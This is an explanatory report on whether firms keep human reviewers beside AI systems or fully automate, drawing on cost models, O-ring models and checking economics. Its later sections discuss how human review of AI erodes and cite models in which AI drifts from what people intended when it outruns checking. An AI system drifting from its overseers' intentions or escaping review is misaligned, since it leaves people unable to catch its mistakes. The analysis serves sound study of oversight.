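# Human-in-the-loop or fully automated: which arrangement prevails in practice, and why

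## What the two arrangements are, and what it means for one to prevail

When a machine can do work that people used to do, the organisation in charge has to choose between two arrangements. It can keep people beside the machine to approve or correct its output, which engineers call "human in the loop", or it can let the machine finish each case with nobody involved, which is full automation. Firms faced this choice with lifts, autopilots and cheque-processing machines long before they had artificial intelligence (AI). It has come up again with AI agents, especially in office work. An agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions such as sending an email or moving money, whereas earlier chatbots only wrote text.

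This report is about which arrangement organisations settle on, and why, whereas much of the public argument is about which is safer or fairer. Finding out which one prevails is mostly a matter of counting, but two careful people can classify the same system in opposite ways.

### One refund, four ways

For example, a customer might write to an online shop to say that a kettle arrived broken and ask for £40 back. A person or a program then has to look up the order, compare the request with the shop's policy, decide whether to approve it, and release the money if so.

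A clerk can do all of it, using a computer only to store the order and move the payment.

Alternatively, an AI system reads the message, finds the order and drafts a decision (pay £40, item damaged in transit), and nothing happens until the clerk presses "approve" or "reject". This arrangement has a **human in the loop**, meaning that a person must act on or approve each case before it takes effect. The clerk's hours still grow with the number of requests. Checking a draft may take the clerk much less time than deciding from scratch, or almost as long.

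In a third version, called **exception handling**, the AI pays or refuses ordinary requests by itself and passes unusual ones to the clerk, such as a claim for £900 or a fifth broken kettle from the same customer. Software companies recommend something close to this. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a refund agent among its examples, and also a tool that lets an agent hand a customer's ticket to a human. According to *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, a summary by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, OpenAI advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to people.

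Finally, the AI can settle every request, including the £900 one. This is **full automation**, in which the machine completes the case with no person acting on it. People still wrote the refund policy, and someone may audit a sample at the end of the month. The definition has to allow for this because, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*, people choose the design, the training data and the question that any such system answers, so a definition that ruled out all human involvement would fit no machine.

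The shop could also have a **human on the loop**, where the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Here, a supervisor would watch the AI settle every payment on a screen and could stop one payment or all of them. This is easy to confuse with exception handling, but the two fail differently. In exception handling, a rule or the AI's own confidence score picks the cases a person sees, so a wrong decision that looks ordinary goes through unreviewed. With a human on the loop, the supervisor has to notice the wrong decisions, with under ten seconds for each payment if there are 3,000 in an eight-hour shift.

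"Partial automation" is the broad term for any arrangement between the clerk working alone and the machine working alone. The machine may do part of every case or all of some cases.

### Why the label alone settles little

Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Crootof and colleagues count as a human in the loop anyone "involved in a single, particular decision" made together with an algorithm, and they acknowledge that this includes people whom others would place on the loop. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list both approaches as ways to achieve proper oversight. In the wording that *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". "On the loop" covers intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring it in use, so an engineer who never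 sees a live refund could be on the loop.

Scholars disagree more deeply about whether a human in the loop must have meaningful influence over the result. Some legal scholars require it, but Crootof and colleagues deliberately do not. They count a clerk who approves everything unread, because laws regularly put people in that position and a definition that excluded them would hide the problem. Formal approval without real examination of the case is called rubber-stamping. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes three set-ups that share the name "human-in-the-loop": trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close interaction during the work. It argues that they can lead to vastly different outcomes.

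The formal definition is more practical for counting, because an outsider can usually find out whether a system waits for a click but can seldom find out what the person clicking was thinking. But the count of humans in the loop will then include some arrangements that are in effect fully automated, even though someone is paid to click.

### Scales of automation

Engineers noticed long ago that "manual" and "automatic" are the ends of a range. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Some of these arms could already run a short routine alone, such as taking a nut off a bolt, between commands from a distant operator, so it mattered in practice who was in control at a given moment. The scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person makes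 every decision. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level up, it carries the action out unless the person stops it in time. At the highest, the computer acts and need not inform anybody.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out) and argued that each can be automated to a different level. At the refund desk, for example, the AI might look up the order and send the money with no human involvement, while a clerk decides whether to pay or refuse. A single automation level for the whole desk would not show this difference.

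Later scales serve particular industries. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars from level zero, where the driver does everything, to level five, where the car can do everything in all conditions. Crootof and colleagues warn that these levels describe what the car can do, not who is involved. Someone in a level-five car may still be able to take control and have a legal incentive to do so.

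Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build their scheme on that separation. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to run without its user, and they name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that capability does not fix the level, they imagine one agent with the same tools and the same request at all five levels. The request is for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. The operator plans the research and calls on the agent for a summary or a line of code. The observer receives a finished report and can intervene along the way only with an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scheme to grade the risk of agents that organisations build in-house.

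Feng and colleagues' term "approver" is misleading. The agent turns to this user only when it hits an obstacle or reaches a consequential action, so the arrangement is exception handling rather than approval of each case. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem even there, since a user the agent seldom consults may stop paying attention.

If autonomy is a design decision, we have to observe how a firm runs an AI system, because we can't infer it from how capable the system is. A firm can require human approval for every step a very capable agent takes, or let a mediocre agent run alone on a simple enough job.

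### What to count

A decision settles one case, such as whether to refund a customer for a kettle. A task is a kind of work, such as approving refunds. A job is the set of tasks that one person holds, and the refund clerk probably also calms angry customers, chases couriers and trains new staff. A firm contains many jobs. Each of these levels can be automated to a different degree, so the degree at one level can't be inferred from the degree at another.

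The economics paper *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into smaller steps. Its example is a data scientist who defines the business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts the report and presents the findings. Suppose the data scientist does the first and last steps by hand and gives the middle three to an AI system in one request, checking only the drafted report. The fetching and analysis then run without human review, so two of the five steps are automated. But the worker now has three tasks (defining the question, getting the report made and checked, and presenting the findings) and takes part in all of them. The workflow is therefore 40% automated when measured by steps and 0% when measured by tasks. The task figure is always 0% in this model because a task is defined as a unit of human work, and a string of AI steps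 always ends in a human check.

Whether a system counts as fully automated also depends on where the task begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. Lifts are fully automated if the task is moving the car to the requested floor, which human operators used to do. If the task includes summoning the car and choosing the floor, the passenger is a human in the loop on every trip.

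A real bank better illustrates how far the levels can diverge. *Upstairs, Downstairs*, by Autor, Levy and Murnane, examines what happened when a large American bank began to process cheques as digital images. Downstairs, in deposit processing, computers took over core tasks from workers with a high-school education, and the remaining jobs became more specialised. Upstairs, a second department handled exceptions, such as overdrafts and requests to stop a cheque. The same technology led the bank to combine tasks there that it had kept separate, and demand for particular skills rose. It is true that the bank automated cheque processing, but that description would be a poor guide to the work upstairs. The same group of managers oversaw both departments. Computers took over the tasks that follow fixed rules, but the researchers write in the Boston Fed's plain-language account of the study that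 management played a key role in how the remaining tasks were organised into jobs, at least in the short run.

Invented figures for the refund desk can show the same thing. The shop receives 1,000 requests a day. Of these, 950 are ordinary and take a clerk 4 minutes each, while the other 50 are awkward and take 40 minutes each. The shop then installs an AI system that closes the ordinary 95% alone and passes the awkward 5% to a clerk. Over the next few years the business grows and requests triple.

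| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Closed by the machine | 0 | 2,850 (95%) |
| Closed by clerks | 1,000 | 150 (5%) |
| Clerk hours per day | 97 | 100 |
| Clerks, at six hours of casework each | about 16 | about 17 |

Nineteen in twenty customers now get an answer that no person has looked at, so for them the desk is fully automated. But the shop also employs one more refund clerk than before. Its managers could accurately say both that AI runs refunds and that human staff remain central to the service. Similarly, a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel may still rely on remote staff.

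### Four measures of "prevailing"

The *share of decisions* is the most direct measure, and at the refund desk the machine's share is 95%. It is also the easiest measure to inflate. It counts a £10 refund the same as a £900 one. If the ordinary requests average £30 and the awkward ones £300, clerks still decide requests worth about a third of the money. Machines also often make decisions that no person would have made before, such as scoring every card payment for fraud, and these raise the machine's share without displacing anyone. The evidence for this measure comes from decision logs in lending, trading and content moderation, operating data from transport, and usage logs from AI agents.

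*Share of labour cost* is the fraction of the human work, valued at what it would cost to pay people for it, that the machine has taken over. Handling all 3,000 requests by hand would take 290 hours a day. The machine saves 190 of those hours, or about 66%, which is well below 95% because the cases it leaves to people are the slow ones. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, use this measure for tasks that computer vision could help with. They estimate that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such tasks, mostly by automating the tasks in part. Like most such figures, this one comes from a cost model of what would be worthwhile, and firms may have automated more or less than that.

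*Headcount* is the measure workers and governments care about, and it can give the opposite result from both measures above. At the refund desk it rose, but without the growth in requests the shop would have needed about six clerks instead of sixteen. Headcount is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how demand changed, and in real cases other changes can affect it too. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) reports that the bank in the cheque study had more than doubled its retail business in a decade, mostly by buying smaller banks. A count of its clerks would mix the effect of the imaging machines with the effect of the takeovers. Most of the evidence on headcount comes from histories of occupations and surveys of companies. The histories are stronger evidence because they cover enough time for demand to respond.

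Arrangements also differ in *how long they last*. A firm that keeps a person on every case this year may be doing so only until it trusts the system. OpenAI's advice to plan for human intervention, as BABL AI reports it, applies particularly to the early stages of deployment, so a survey taken during a wave of new installations will find many human approvers whose employers never meant to keep them in that role. In Demirer and colleagues' theory, a firm fits AI into its existing jobs in the short run and redraws the jobs in the long run. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement permanently. Data from a single point in time can't show whether an arrangement is temporary or permanent. Occupations that were automated decades ago can help, and so can companies that removed their staff and later hired them back, but generalising from either means assuming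 that today's AI resembles the older machines in the respects that matter.

Controlled experiments and clinical trials measure none of the four. They test whether a person, a machine or the pair makes fewer mistakes, which is a reason to choose an arrangement but does not show that anyone chose it. Law also influences the choice without showing which arrangement was chosen. It prohibits some arrangements and determines who pays when the machine refunds the wrong customer or misses a tumour, which changes what each arrangement costs the firm.

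## Cost models: when it pays to stop short of full automation

Cost, like law, distrust and habit, can keep people working alongside a machine. Each further gain in an AI system's accuracy tends to cost more than the one before. At some point the next gain costs more than the wages it would save, and a firm that cares only about cost will stop there and pay people to do the rest. Li and colleagues, who produced the 11% estimate mentioned earlier, modeled this choice using data on work that computer vision could do.

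### Uncertainty as work

A car-part inspector's job is to find out whether each part is sound. Information theory measures the uncertainty before inspection as entropy, which grows with the number of possible answers and is largest when all of them are equally likely. Entropy is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for a yes/no question with even odds, and 6.2 for a question with 500 equally likely answers, such as which species an animal belongs to.

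A vision system that looks at the part first removes some of the uncertainty. What it leaves is called its loss, and a person then has to bring that down to the level the job requires. Li and colleagues set this level at the error rate of the people who do the job now, so a machine only has to match an ordinary worker. They also assume that human working time is proportional to the uncertainty that people have to resolve. The share of human time the machine saves, which they call the labour substitution ratio, is then:

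r = min( (task entropy − model loss) / (task entropy − required entropy), 1 )

The cap is 1 because a system that is better than the job requires still can't save more than all of the work. In the paper, r = 1 means full automation, and any value between 0 and 1 means partial automation.

Suppose the inspection has to be 99% accurate and the system reaches 95%. If the system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy and is the same for every part, 95% accuracy leaves an entropy of 0.199 and 99% leaves 0.056. The ratio is (0.693 − 0.199) / (0.693 − 0.056), or about 0.78, so people still do 22% of the original work. Li and colleagues convert accuracy into loss with a curve fitted to their own image-recognition experiments instead of this textbook formula, which gives a ratio of about 0.83 for the same example.

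The link between uncertainty and working time rests mainly on the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from psychology experiments of the 1950s that reaction time in a choice task rises linearly with entropy. Those experiments timed quick responses, so the law may not apply to slower work such as diagnosing an X-ray. I worry more about the formula's assumption that the inspector can start exactly where the machine stopped.

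If the machine is right on 95 parts in 100 but nobody knows which five are wrong, the inspector may have to recheck all 100, and the cost of doing so could offset much of the 78%.

### What accuracy costs

Firms must also weigh the cost of the system. In the cost model, they fine-tune a ready-made vision model, which means training it further on examples of their own task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one such model in 80 set-ups, varying the number of possible answers, the amount of data and the size of the model, and fitted a curve to the results. Loss fell as each input grew, but by less and less. They estimate that a small set-up saves 80% of the human time on a yes/no task. Using four times the data, five times the training and a model twenty times as large raises the saving only to 91%. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same expansion raises it from 35% to 75%.

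The firm picks the accuracy that minimizes the combined cost of the system and the remaining human work. The table below shows this calculation for a firm that spends £1 million a year on yes/no inspection at 99% accuracy. The system costs are invented, and the savings come from the textbook version of the formula.

| Accuracy of the system | Yearly cost of the system | Wages saved by one firm | Net gain for one firm | Net gain for ten firms sharing |
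|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £200,000 | £578,000 | £378,000 | £5.58m |
| 95% | £280,000 | £776,000 | £496,000 | £7.48m |
| 98% | £480,000 | £934,000 | £454,000 | £8.86m |
| 99% | £750,000 | £1,000,000 | £250,000 | £9.25m |

A firm on its own stops at 95% because going on to 98% would save another £158,000 in wages but cost another £200,000. In the last column, ten identical firms share one system (ignoring the small extra cost of running it on more parts). The step from 98% to 99% still costs £270,000, but it now saves £660,000, so the ten firms automate fully. The task and technology are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from deployment scale, meaning how many users share one system and its fixed cost.

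### From 2.4% to 95.8%

Li and colleagues made this calculation for 420 visual tasks in the American economy. They took the accuracy each task requires from a survey of 3,778 people covering 263 occupations. Li and colleagues call the respondents domain experts, but they were adults recruited through the online platform Prolific who said they knew the occupation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers reviewed its estimates.

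The estimate of engineering costs is based on a single IBM project, updated to 2024. It puts the cost of a system at about $2.1 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain. Over an assumed five-year life, the system would have to save roughly $770,000 a year in wages to cover engineering costs alone, and few firms spend that much on one visual task.

When each firm builds its own system, the work worth automating therefore accounts for only 10.8% of the pay for all work that computer vision could technically do. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, since most firms are small. When one system serves the whole economy, the total rises to 99.6%, and full automation alone covers 95.8%.

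The paper's conclusion that partial automation is often permanent holds only if firms keep building their own systems. Partial automation makes up more than three quarters of what firms automate alone, but less than 4% of what they automate with a system shared by everyone. Sharing makes most of this difference even when it is limited to firms within each narrow industry group. The total is then already 96.7%, and where automation is still partial, the machine does 93% of the visual work on average.

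Some work stays only partly automated even then. Zoologists spend 13% of their time identifying and counting animals, with more than 250 possible answers. At the scale of an industry group, the model automates less than half of that time, and none of it fully. Airport security screeners, by contrast, spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks that have at most 15 possible answers, such as looking for suspicious bags, and the model fully automates nearly all of it at the same scale.

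The 95.8% is also less dramatic than it looks, because "full automation" in this model covers only the visual part of a task. A lorry driver who checks a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tyres, and those parts stay with the driver. A task can therefore count as fully automated while a person still acts on every case. Even with one system for the whole economy, the work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all American pay.

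### Which case looks like AI sold as a service

A shop that wants an AI refund clerk today is unlikely to train its own model. It can rent one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for a price per use, and so can every other shop, which spreads the cost of making the model accurate over an enormous number of users. But each shop bears its own costs of connecting the model to its order system, writing down its refund rules and testing the result. Its position is therefore somewhere between the shared case and the firm building alone, probably nearer the shared case for work that is much the same from firm to firm.

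General models can also be much larger than the ones in the study. The largest model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large language models can have more than a thousand times as many. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that very large models would "trivially" achieve full automation at reasonable levels of complexity, but they left such models out because most industrial vision tasks are simple enough not to need them. That choice is sensible for a factory with one camera, but their estimate of how steeply costs rise therefore comes from a kind of system that many office firms will never build.

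The computer vision tasks in the study also lack much of what makes office work hard to automate. Each ends in a choice from a fixed list, whereas a reply to an angry customer is open-ended, and an agent may have to get twenty actions right in a row. The model also treats all mistakes alike. It counts missing a weapon and searching a harmless bag as one error each, although the first is far worse, and a firm that has to answer for such errors may keep people on the task long after the formula has reached 1. Other omissions understate the case for automation. Li and colleagues count only saved wages, at a fixed volume of work, so their model leaves out any gain from a system being faster or more accurate than the people it replaces.

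"Long run" is a strong phrase for a model that takes the quality of the starting technology as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) instead assumes that machines become more productive at a task as data on it accumulate. In the first case it analyses, full automation of the economy is inevitable in the limit, however little data there is at the start and however unevenly tasks benefit from more. When tasks depend heavily on one another, more investment also goes to those with the least data, so they catch up. The result gives no date for full automation, and it requires data to keep growing without bound for every task, which is more plausible for card payments than for rare surgical complications. Still, it shows that lasting partial automation depends on the cost of accuracy staying high.

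### When the steps multiply

Li and colleagues add up the values of individual tasks, assuming that automating one doesn't change the value of the others. This simplifies the calculation but is wrong for many jobs, such as cooking, where getting one step wrong can make the whole meal inedible.

The economist Michael Kremer modeled production of this kind in 1993. His model became known as the O-ring model, after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the product however good the others are. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) applied the idea to automation. A step that is a little unreliable hardly matters when most of the others are likely to fail anyway, but it matters a great deal once machines have made the others reliable, so the remaining human steps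 become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to AI in *O-Ring Automation* and add the worker's time. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the steps of a job, and does each step better with more time. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can spend those hours on the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, models a job with n steps and a worker who has h hours and produces a units of quality per hour. If the worker does every step by hand and divides the hours evenly, the job yields (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines of quality θ take over k of the steps and the worker divides the same hours evenly among the rest, it yields θᵏ × (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

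For example, suppose a job has four steps, the worker has eight hours a day, and each hour spent on a step adds one unit of quality. A worker doing every step by hand spends two hours on each, for a quality of 2. The machine's quality is also 2.

| Steps done by machine | Hours for each human step | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67 ≈ 38 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
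| 3 | 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64 |
| 4 | none | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |

Output quadruples even though the machine does no step better than the worker did. Even a machine with a quality of 0.85, less than half the worker's, would raise output slightly if it took over one step. But if the machine takes the fourth step too, output drops from 64 back to 16. To replace the person without lowering output, the machine would need a quality of 8, far more than it needed for the first three steps. In practice slightly less would do, because the firm also saves a wage.

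The example favours the worker by assuming that eight hours on a step produce four times the quality of two. A lawyer who prepares for four times as long may not negotiate four times better. Suppose quality stops improving at 3. The last human step is still worth keeping, since output is 24 with the person and 16 without, but it takes only three hours. One person could do it for two such jobs and have time left over, so the firm needs fewer people unless it sells more. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans therefore says that anyone forecasting jobs from AI's reach should first ask, among other things, whether freed attention really improves quality and how far demand will grow.

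Because of this multiplication, automating one step changes the return to automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb therefore find that a firm may do best to adopt several machines at once, even when the technology improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues find similar jumps when AI performs a chain of steps and a human checks only the end result. In one of their illustrations, each step costs 1.41 by hand. A single automated step also costs 1.41, so a firm that tried AI on one step at a time would see no gain and wrongly conclude that it was useless. A chain of three automated steps costs 0.94 per step, a third less, but a chain of four costs more per step than a chain of three.

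### The last human step

So far the O-ring argument favours keeping people, but for a different reason from Li and colleagues' model. In their model, people remain because the last few points of accuracy are too expensive for one firm, and sharing the expense removes most of that reason. In the O-ring model, a machine must be better, not just cheaper, to displace the last person, although a large pool of customers may pay for that improvement.

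*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two essential parts. As long as only people can do one of the parts, more and better machines make human work relatively scarcer, and labour's share of output rises towards 100%. But if machines can do both parts, labour's share eventually falls towards zero. People and machines change from complements to substitutes, even though the machines are no better at the part they already did.

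Growiec illustrates this by comparing Kodak with Instagram. Kodak automated gradually and employed about 145,300 people at its peak. Instagram started with a team of fifteen and let customers share pictures without any human input from the company. The comparison is loose because the two workforces did different parts of the work. Kodak manufactured film, while Instagram depends on phones and networks that other companies build and run.

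Imas adds the firm's incentive. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task. The firm still needs the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but it saves the whole wage if this was the last human task in the job. The firm therefore has a strong incentive to automate the last step, even though the table above shows that this step is the hardest to take over. A reader commenting on the essay inferred that office workers will become more and more valuable, then quite suddenly stop being valuable. Gans is more cautious, and expects the effect on wages to become hard to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the worker's contribution and the firm's alternative to the worker improve together.

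Neither Gans and Goldfarb's theory nor Growiec's shows how many real jobs have steps that multiply, but the argument leads to a testable prediction that full automation should come first to narrow jobs. Imas gives the example of long-haul trucking, where driving is most of the work, and contrasts it with management consulting, which combines at least seven or eight tasks and scores much higher on the usual indices of exposure to AI.

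## Checking costs and competition: whether human review lasts

In the O-ring models, a person keeps a job by doing some step better than the machine. But many people who work alongside AI do none of the steps and only check the output. A firm that cares about cost will therefore keep them only while the checking is worth what it costs.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a company's AI system pays suppliers' invoices and a clerk looks at each payment before it goes out. The clerk's review saves money only when the AI has made a mistake and the clerk notices it. Review therefore pays when:

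AI error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss per error > cost of the review

If the AI gets 2% of invoices wrong, the clerk catches 60% of the mistakes and a mistake costs $500 on average, a review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6. That pays for 12 minutes of the clerk's time at $30 an hour. If a better model gets only 0.2% of invoices wrong and the clerk still catches 60% of the mistakes, a review saves $0.60, which pays for 72 seconds.

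The rule leaves out the correct payments that a clerk blocks by mistake. When the AI's error rate is 0.2%, the clerk catches 12 bad payments in every 10,000. If blocking a good payment also costs $500, then 12 wrongly blocked payments in 10,000 cancel the benefit. At an error rate of 2%, it would take 120 wrongly blocked payments to do so. A reviewer therefore has to become more accurate as the AI improves to remain useful.

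The $500 is only an average. For an invoice on which a mistake would cost $50,000, review is worth $60 even at the lower error rate. So if a firm can tell in advance which mistakes would be expensive, better AI is a reason to move to exception handling, but not necessarily to full automation.

The company counts only its own losses when deciding how much to pay for a review. If the AI wrongly refuses an invoice, the supplier may bear most of the damage. The table shows the most the company would pay for a review, and how much review time that buys, if it bears all, half or a fifth of the loss.

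| AI error rate | Company bears all of the loss | Company bears half | Company bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6.00 (12 minutes) | $3.00 (6 minutes) | $1.20 (2.4 minutes) |
| 0.2% | $0.60 (72 seconds) | $0.30 (36 seconds) | $0.12 (14 seconds) |

A firm may therefore drop review because mistakes have become rare, which is sensible, or because the losses fall on other people. A $2 review is well worth having at an error rate of 2%, but a company that bears only a fifth of the loss from each mistake will not pay for it.

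### Cheap work, expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will increasingly leave AI unchecked at other people's expense. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the task, called the verification cost, equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to appear, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error can appear in milliseconds, but a bad venture-capital investment may take years to show. The delay raises the cost even if the inspection is short, because someone has to answer for the result in the meantime.

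Each task also has a verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to check it, which plays the same role as the $6 above. If the machine is cheaper than a person and checking fits the budget, the firm can automate safely. If the machine is cheaper but checking exceeds the budget, the task falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm there can still gain by using the machine unchecked, as long as its share of the expected damage is smaller than the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow because firms can add computing power much faster than they can train experts. Hiring better experts may not help if their pay rises faster than their speed.

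They give two reasons why human review would erode even where it works today. The first, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop", is that people learn to check work by doing it. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the total hours people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. Suppose a junior spends 50 hours a month on routine work and 10 on practice. If AI takes over 40 of the routine hours, the total drops from 60 to 20. Experience eventually falls by two thirds, and checking the same task costs three times as much.

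As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the first step in their argument, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking. Studies of doctors who lose skill can test that more directly. Firms could replace some of the lost experience with simulated practice, but Catalini and colleagues argue that a machine can also learn any task that can be simulated perfectly.

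The second reason is the "Codifier's Curse". When the clerk corrects a payment, the correction can become training data for the next version of the AI, so experts who check AI output are paid for work that makes them less necessary later. Refusing the work achieves little, because someone else with similar knowledge will probably accept it. If this effect is strong, it weakens Li and colleagues' case for lasting partial automation, which depends on accuracy staying expensive.

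Catalini and colleagues say they demonstrate that keeping humans in the loop is unstable, but much of that instability comes from their assumptions. Given their formulas, they do prove that enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate. They also prove that if human practice shrinks and nothing replaces it, experience falls, checking becomes more expensive, and the share of work that firms can afford to check shrinks or stays the same. But they assume that practice shrinks as machines improve. They take wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they leave the Codifier's Curse out of the core model to keep it simple. They also partly assume the harm, because AI systems in the model drift away from what people intended whenever machines can do more than people can check. Human review can survive in the model if better tools cut the time it takes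 to check an AI's work.

A firm could also have a second AI system do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that similar systems tend to share blind spots, so the second may approve the first's mistakes, but it may still be worth using. At an error rate of 2%, an AI check that costs one cent and catches half the mistakes saves $5 per invoice. It also halves the error rate that the clerk faces, which reduces the value of the clerk's review to $3, or less if the remaining mistakes are harder to catch. The firm then has to compare human review with a cheaper AI check as well as with no review at all.

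### How hard the reviewer looks

In the examples so far, the clerk always catches 60% of mistakes. In practice, clerks decide how carefully to check, and they have less to lose from a bad payment than the company does.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and not check the result. The worker chooses the option with the best balance of success and effort, and the firm has to accept that choice.

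In the paper's example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the firm. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses an average of 1.4 points from extra failures. A worker with no talent for checking will therefore delegate if doing the task by hand takes effort equal to 1.5 points, but not if it takes 1.25. When the worker delegates to avoid 1.5 points of effort, the firm loses 2.6 points from extra failures and gets back only 0.45 from the lighter workload.

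Suppose the second worker, who still does everything by hand, gradually gets better at spotting AI errors. Nothing changes at first. Then, at a certain level of skill, the worker switches all at once to delegating every task and checking the results with moderate care. The worker catches only about 22% of the AI's errors, so the success rate drops from 75% to about 71%, and the firm is worse off because the worker's checking improved. With still more skill, the worker catches enough errors for the firm to gain from the AI.

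A better AI can do similar damage. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation leaves the worker only 0.7 points worse off. Even with no skill at checking, the second worker now stops doing the task by hand, and the success rate on the task falls from 75% to 70%.

The switches are sudden partly because Huang and colleagues assume that the gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, which makes it best to delegate either everything or nothing. When they instead make each further increase in delegation more costly, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change is smoother. Workers still delegate too much in that version.

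Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician from a study of chest X-rays. A case counted as right only if all 14 diagnoses matched those of experts. Of 38 cases, the clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15, in about a third less time than the clinician took alone. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues do not present the exercise as a test.

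One remedy in the model is to pay workers for observable checking, which leads more of them to check. A real firm would have to make sure it was rewarding the checking and not just the time a file stays open.

The firm can also change who has the final say. In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model (*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*), an AI's choices may be closer to what the firm wants, but a person whose opinion can't change the outcome has little reason to study the case. A firm that needs human effort is therefore more likely to give the person authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

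In Miller's (2020) account for Stanford's business school, Susan Athey says that a firm may want people in charge even when the AI would decide better, because "that motivates them to pay attention". When the AI is in charge and people catch its errors, the arrangement works best if the AI is wrong often enough to keep them alert. Athey and colleagues also find cases where the firm does best with an AI whose choices its staff dislike, because the staff then have a reason to do the work needed to overrule it.

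In the invoice example, this makes the value of review fall faster. If the clerk's catch rate drops from 60% to 20% as mistakes become rare, a review at an error rate of 0.2% is worth $0.20 instead of $0.60. The company could keep the clerk alert by using a worse AI, but it would then have to pay for the extra mistakes. For routine payments, removing the clerk may be cheaper.

### The argument from competition

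Some writers on AI safety expect competition to remove human reviewers whether or not anyone thinks it wise. One idea is that AI would be safer if it only gave advice and left every action to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that firms would not stick to this restriction because people are slow.

The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 6 minutes to approve it. Removing the person makes the process only 10% faster. But if the AI takes one minute and approval still takes six, removing the person makes the process seven times as fast. Firms may then accept an AI that is worse than a person in other respects because it is so much faster.

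Gwern adds that people can become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, people at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how review might disappear inside a firm, in a story it labels fictional and speculative. People check the AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. Competitors that keep theirs lose out. The story isn't evidence that firms behave this way, but the mistake it describes is plausible, because a clean record can mean less than it seems to. If a reviewer finds no errors in 500 cases, the rate of errors that the reviewer would catch could still be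 about 0.6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the true error rate could be 1%, and review could still be worth $3 per invoice.

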